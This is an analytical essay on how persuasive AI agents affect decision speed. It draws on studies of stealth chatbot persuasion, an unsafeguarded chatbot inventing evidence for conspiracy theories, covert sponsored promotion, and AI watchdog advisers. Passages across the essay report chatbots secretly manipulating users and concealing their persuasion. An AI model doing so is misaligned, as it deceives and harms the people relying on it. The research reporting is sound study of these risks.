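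An AI agent working for a bidder presumably counts as acting on the bidder's behalf, so it would break Florida's rule by emailing every official in the department, just as a human lobbyist would by calling them. Stealth persuasion is harder to police, because an agent that gets favourable remarks into the trade newsletters those officials read has not contacted anyone about the tender.

### When the suspected manipulator is a machine

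The best-known corporate case is a fraud against Arup, the British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but the doubts went away after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

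The employee in this case was suspicious at first, but the fraudsters ended that suspicion with what seemed to be the strongest possible proof. Security advisers usually recommend two checks that don't depend on how the employee feels: calling the supposed sender back on a number the company already has, and requiring a second person to approve large transfers. A call-back takes minutes if the finance chief is at her desk and perhaps a day if she is on a plane, a short delay for a payment of this size.

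The call-back is quick because the finance chief only has to say whether she sent the request. But it wouldn't help with the supplier's AI agent, which really does represent the supplier and says so. A director who phones the supplier can confirm that the letter is genuine, but finding out whether it is misleading takes an independent check that could occupy the board for two weeks.

A second approver can help with both problems, but only if that person has not heard the same pitch. If the second signatory had joined the Arup video call, the fake colleagues might have convinced both people. Approval by someone who sees only the documents is safer. A persuasive agent can weaken this check without forging anything if it writes to the whole board, because every approver then hears the same pitch.

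Government agencies face manipulation in public consultations. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted more than 8.5 million, many under the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A college student had used software to submit another 7.7 million opposing the repeal.

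The FCC voted to repeal net neutrality rules on schedule in December 2017, although state attorneys general and others had asked it to postpone the vote because of fake public comments. The following year, its chairman said the agency would rebuild its comment system and include a test to keep out bots. The FCC had a good argument for not delaying. US agencies must address the significant points that comments raise, but they don't have to follow the majority, so they can answer a point once however many times it is submitted.

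That argument is weaker when the comments are all different. In 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Before Weiss withdrew them, they made up more than half of the comments the federal website had received, and people shown a mixture of real and generated comments could not tell them apart. Today's models could also give each comment its own technical objection. An agency would then have to read far more material and answer every significant point in it, whether or not it suspected the commenters. The decision would take longer because of the workload rather than suspicion, but from outside the delay would look much like defensive slowing.

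The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to group identical comments. Such software helps agencies read comments faster, but they still have to decide what to do with a comment that a real citizen asked a chatbot to write. That comment expresses her own opinion as much as a letter drafted by her lawyer would.

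Reddit responded to a case of AI persuasion by removing the accounts involved. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The AI accounts posed as various people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, and in some conditions tailored their arguments to what they could infer about the user. The forum's members were not told, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them afterwards. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

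Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. Reddit's chief executive then announced that the site would use outside services to check that users are human. None of this slowed anyone's decisions, because the members did not know they had a reason to take extra time to think, and the institutions acted only after the persuasion had ended.

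The accounts misrepresented who was speaking, so a check that users are human would catch them. The same check would exclude an AI that argued openly and honestly, but not a person who copied every comment from ChatGPT.

### Honest parties wait too

Scams are rare, so even an accurate filter delays many honest payments. According to UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, one in 10,188 Faster Payments led to a scam in 2021. If a bank's software flagged 90% of scams and 0.1% of honest payments, then out of about a million payments it would catch about 90 of the 100 scams and delay about 1,000 honest payments, or 11 for every scam caught. If it flagged 1% of honest payments, it would delay about 110 for every scam caught.

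If AI made scams ten times as common, the more accurate version of this filter would hold only about one honest payment for each scam, which would make delays easier to justify.

Waiting can do harm. Some respondents told the FCA that a shop might assume a held payment had been cancelled and not send the goods, and then receive the money days later. In the United States, InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports that a trade group for brokers supported short delays but warned that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts. Frontier Economics found more friction in British payments after the new policies, but no clear sign that people used Faster Payments less.

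People may also take a delay as a bad sign about whoever imposes it or asks for it. A supplier told to wait two weeks could conclude that the board dislikes the offer or is planning to cheat. In *Trustors’ disregard for trustees deciding quickly or slowly in three experiments*, Cabrales, Espín and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of this worry with 1,872 people. One player could send money to another, and the experimenters tripled it. The second player then decided whether to return a fair share. Some second players had to decide within ten seconds, others had to wait at least ten seconds, and the first player knew which.

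Earlier studies had found that people place less trust in someone who chooses to think before being generous. Cabrales and colleagues therefore expected a forced wait to reduce trust too, but it didn't. In the first experiment, players sent an average of $4.54 to partners who had to wait and $4.92 to partners who had to hurry, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other two experiments, players could only send everything or nothing. In the second, 51.5% trusted a partner who had to wait and 50.3% trusted one who had to hurry. In the third, the shares were 50.5% and 48.1%, and the comparison was precise enough to rule out a loss of trust of more than about five percentage points.

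The likely reason is that a wait imposed from outside reveals nothing about the person waiting. This suggests that a board should adopt a standing two-week wait for all contracts above a certain value, well before any AI agent writes to the board. A supplier who hears that the rule applies to everyone has little reason to feel accused, but has more reason if the board invents a review for that supplier alone.

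The evidence for that advice is weak. The delays lasted ten seconds, the players were strangers who met once, and Cabrales and colleagues doubt that the result extends to much longer waits. The first player also lost nothing when the other delayed, while a supplier waiting for an answer may have idle machines.

Customers whose own money is on hold react quite differently. Of the 42 American banks that had used holds, 19 reported negative reactions, 7 reported positive reactions, and 7 said that customers had closed their accounts. A fraud analyst at a Pennsylvania bank said that reactions often improve once people realise that somebody was trying to defraud them. Unlike the participants in the laboratory, these customers had lost access to their savings, and the bank was telling them, in effect, that someone had fooled them.

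### Pressure to answer anyway

Many people dislike even a short wait. In the two online experiments, about 40% of the players who had to wait ten seconds clicked too early, even though this cancelled the deal and could cost them money. Cabrales and colleagues suspect that these workers just wanted to finish the job.

Institutions face similar pressure from customers who can go elsewhere, like the payer who takes a refused payment to another bank. Larger companies can also agree with their bank that the payment-delay rule won't apply to them. The manufacturer might well do this, since a supplier that isn't paid on time may stop delivering. By opting out, the manufacturer would give up the protection before anyone tried to deceive it.

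Sellers create deadlines of their own. An *exploding offer*, such as a discount that ends on Friday, expires before the other side has time to compare it with alternatives. Cabrales and colleagues cite research in which such offers tend to make markets less efficient, and the usual recommendation is to give people more time. A board can test a deadline by asking for another week. If the supplier then drops the deadline, it was probably meant to prevent checking. A refusal doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest supplier with a real production schedule may also have to refuse.

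Public authorities can't always delay a decision when they suspect manipulation. Under the EU's Services Directive, many applications for permission to provide a service count as approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. The authority can extend the period once if the case is complex, and countries can make exceptions to protect important public interests. Where this rule applies, an official who suspects that an AI-written application is hiding something has to find grounds for refusing it before the deadline, or it will be approved.

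## When would strong AI persuasion speed a decision, and when would it slow one?

An official facing a legal deadline has little control over how long a decision takes, but most counterparts can answer quickly if an argument convinces them or take longer if it makes them suspicious. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects combine.

Suppose a decision normally takes *D* days. If the counterpart does not become suspicious, strong persuasion cuts this to *kD* days, where *k* is a fraction between 0 and 1. With probability *s* the counterpart does become suspicious, and the decision takes the usual *D* days plus *R* days of review. The expected time is

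(1 − *s*)*kD* + *s*(*D* + *R*)

Persuasion slows decisions down on average when this is more than *D*, which happens when

*s* > (1 − *k*)*D* / ((1 − *k*)*D* + *R*)

Suppose a board normally takes ten days, and a convinced board takes two, so *D* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If a suspicious board adds 30 days of review, the threshold is 8/38, or about 21%. If it adds only two days, the threshold is 8/10, or 80%.

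| Share of boards that become suspicious | Average decision with a 30-day review | Average decision with a 2-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 days | 3.0 days |
| 20% | 9.6 days | 4.0 days |
| 30% | 13.4 days | 5.0 days |
| 50% | 21.0 days | 7.0 days |
| 90% | 36.2 days | 11.0 days |

A buyer reordering a standard part can probably check the offer in two days, so strong AI persuasion would save time even if most buyers were suspicious. But if the purchase is a three-year contract that takes a month to review, a little suspicion would cancel the time saved.

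Extra skill does little to raise the threshold. With a 30-day review, even a persuader that got an instant yes from every unsuspicious board would raise it only from 21% to 25%. More skill can also lengthen the average decision if it makes boards warier. Suppose a moderately good agent halves the usual ten days and makes 10% of boards suspicious, while a brilliant one cuts the ten days to two but makes 20% suspicious. The average is 8.5 days with the moderately good agent and 9.6 with the brilliant one.

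The model's main omission is refusals. Suppose half of the suspicious boards say no after one day and the rest take the full 40 days. The quick refusals cut the suspicious boards' average to 20.5 days and raise the threshold from 21% to 43%, but they also mean the persuader loses more decisions.

Fixed legal waiting times are also missing. If the law makes a public authority wait eight days before awarding a contract, a convinced authority can save at most two of its ten days. With a 30-day review, suspicion in about 6% of cases would cancel that saving. Other rules limit the review itself, such as those on the payment holds, which can last from four business days to 180 days.

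The model also assumes that suspicion cancels all the time persuasion would have saved. This assumption is probably too strong, since the short warning Orchinik and Rand tested only halved persuasion. A suspicious board may still have fewer doubts to settle than one that never heard the argument.

### Can unnoticed persuasion work?

A persuader could try to keep *s* near zero by hiding the attempt. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this works in their eight-week field experiment. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features of ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

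The chatbot used by 1,422 people had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used an unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them were due to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

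Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers also expressed the effects as votes by treating one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. Stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

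Stealth persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and automation. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject.

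The small number of persuasive messages does not fully explain why the stealth conversations had a weak effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Among people who encountered the argument because of the secret instruction, Kalla and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

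Some people noticed even this restrained attempt. The stealth group was more inclined than the control group to say that the platform was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). It was also slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Kalla and colleagues conclude that companies seeking a large effect have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a customer backlash.

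The evidence for the backlash is thinner than the evidence that stealth is weak. The stealth group trusted the platform about as much as the others and did not send detectably fewer messages. But the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so participants had a reason to stay even if they disliked the chatbot. A company could also train a model to persuade more subtly than a written instruction allows, which the experiment did not test.

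In an earlier pilot on the same platform, researchers had participants discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to tell some of them that social media is good for mental health. Opinions in that group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than in a group that got a balanced account. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, by which time it could be due to chance. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that roughly half of the effect might fade during a 30-day review. A board that takes longer because it is suspicious may therefore also reach a different decision.

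The supplier's agent can't hide that it wants a signature, because it has to ask for one. But it also doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Covert persuasion has the same advantage in a shop, where customers raise the subject themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, when a chatbot promoted sponsored e-books without warning customers, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% of those who used a search engine that listed sponsored titles first. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 41% picked one.

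Afterwards, 22% of people who had used the openly promotional chatbot said they had noticed any bias, compared with 15% of those whose chatbot had concealed its promotion. Some of these reports may have been false alarms, since the published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first.

These shares are a rough guide to *s* for covert selling. In the model with a 30-day review, 22% is just above the threshold and 15% is well below it, so concealment could turn a slower average decision into a faster one. Hiding the promotion also roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search engine. The comparison with a board is loose, because someone who notices a bias towards one novel has little reason to investigate it, while a board that notices a bias in a contract might call its lawyers.

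### Does suspicion appear when people need it?

If people became suspicious mainly when a persuader was misleading them, suspicion would mostly delay decisions about bad offers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found little sign that suspicion works this way. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

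The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. Of the checkable claims that supported the chatbot's side, 26.5% were false when the chatbot promoted the theory and 11.8% were false when it argued against the theory.

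Yet people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the other one, and no more biased. They also thought its arguments were stronger and said they had learned more from it. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but rose more after those that promoted the theory.

Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat believable, so the promoting chatbot agreed with their hunch and the other one challenged it. If so, people become wary of a speaker who contradicts them, whether or not the speaker is honest. A supplier's agent that tells the directors their favourite option is right might then arouse less suspicion than an honest one that calls it a mistake.

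The ratings are not entirely consistent. Ordinary GPT-4o produced much the same pattern in the second experiment, but a pooled analysis of all four experiments found higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. That difference did not vary significantly with how much the chatbot lied, so it is not evidence that people were detecting falsehoods. Costello and colleagues do not reconcile the pooled result with the second experiment.

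People did change their minds when given specific reasons. The researchers told participants who had talked with the promoting chatbot that it had probably misled them, and another chatbot then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

Persuasion also changed what people believed more than what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, three of the four AI models raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. The share who would post in favour of the theory on social media rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but signing a contract is also a public commitment, and a director who signs a bad one may have to answer for it. If boards hesitate in the same way, persuasion will save less time than the change in their opinions suggests.

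Suspicion might still develop as people gain experience of a particular AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, each student's adviser argued for either the right answer or the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure about. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

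| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Students persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed the bad adviser at least as readily as the good one, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

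Trust also seems to start high. In another experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of people the first time it disagreed with them. After four conversations with feedback, it persuaded 90% if it had always been right (not a significant rise) and 55% if it had been wrong half the time. Jones and colleagues infer that people tend to trust AI at first and withdraw that trust when they see it make mistakes.

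In the model, this means that *s* would start low and rise only after bad advice comes to light, so early decisions would be fast and later ones slow. Discovering bad advice can take a long time in business. A board that signs a contract because an agent promises punctual deliveries won't know whether they are punctual until the parts arrive, and by then it may have signed two more contracts with the same supplier.

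People also had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In an experiment with feedback, students who had met the consistently wrong adviser rated innocent error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Which explanation a board believes could affect how long its review takes, because it would have to recheck everything if it thought an agent had orders to mislead, but only the agent's figures if it thought the agent was careless.

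Neither team measured whether suspicion changed how long people took to decide. Their results therefore help estimate *s* but not *R*.

### What could make people more or less suspicious over time

In the model with a 30-day review, each ten-percentage-point increase in suspicion adds 3.8 days to the average decision time. Gradual changes in attitude could therefore affect this time as much as improvements in the AI.

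Most of the available evidence suggests that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it. Average trust in Kalla and colleagues' platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research in which experts came to trust AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people came to see AI as more reliable but became more cautious about whether it kept their data safe.

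Costello and colleagues' results complicate this. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have learned where chatbots go wrong, or they may have differed from other people to begin with. All of this research concerns AI that people use for their own purposes. A director who trusts the assistant that drafts her emails won't necessarily trust a supplier's AI agent.

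Repeated warnings probably become less effective. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites computer security research in which people learned to ignore warnings they saw often, though more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. This evidence is indirect, because a security pop-up interrupts a task, while a persuasion warning is about an argument.

The only evidence on public scandals is an anecdote and a loosely related experiment. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. Kalla and colleagues mention this as an example of what people fear, but they did not measure how it affected users' trust.

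In the related e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. At first, roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then told everyone which books they had promoted and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points where the chatbot had actively promoted titles, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points where a search engine had listed them first. The fall was just as large among people who had known about the promotion from the start.

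Finding out about manipulation therefore made a few people reverse a small decision, while most kept to it. A scandal in the news is different because it reaches people who were never customers of the company at fault. If it raised the share of suspicious boards from 10% to 30%, the average decision time in the model would rise from 5.8 days to 13.4. No experiment described here tests whether a scandal has an effect that large or how long it would last.

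### When the counterpart has its own AI adviser

A board could also use an AI to read the supplier's letters and point out manipulation. In two 2026 experiments with individual users, advisers of this kind reduced the persuader's influence.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. At set points, the chatbot tried to steer them with flattery, favouritism towards a brand or similar tactics. In one case, it praised a hotel and played down another that was cheaper and better rated. For some participants, a separate AI, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation and barked when it detected such a tactic.

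Participants without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those who got a warning they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Those who had to write the dog a reply before continuing followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Forcing people to stop and reflect therefore took more of their time without a clear benefit. But each group had only about 30 people, and nobody booked a real hotel.

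The warnings had this effect even though 80% of participants never used the option to flag a message as manipulative, and those with the dog did not report significantly greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. A survey that asked people whether they were suspicious could miss this kind of resistance.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed adviser with 488 people. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly tried to push them towards a harmful view. After the chatbot's third reply, the adviser warned some participants that the chatbot might be manipulating them. They could then open any reply to see which tactic it contained and what hidden aim the tactic might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the adviser.

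The adviser could read the chatbot's plan for each reply, but a real board would not have that help. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, but failed. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance. The cartoon dog did work from text alone, but the tactics it faced were conspicuous enough for two human coders to agree closely on where they occurred. A skilled negotiating agent's tactics would presumably be harder to detect.

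All participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so the results do not show how the adviser would affect an honest one. A supplier with a good contract might also flatter the board or mention a deadline, and an adviser that flagged every such sentence would raise *s* for everybody.

Even so, an adviser could speed decisions if it made reviews much shorter. Suppose it raises the share of suspicious boards from 20% to 50% but cuts the review from 30 days to two. The average decision time then falls from 9.6 days to 7.0. Neither experiment measured decision time, so this effect is a hypothesis. It is most plausible where the adviser can settle the board's doubts from records it already has, such as past invoices and delivery dates.
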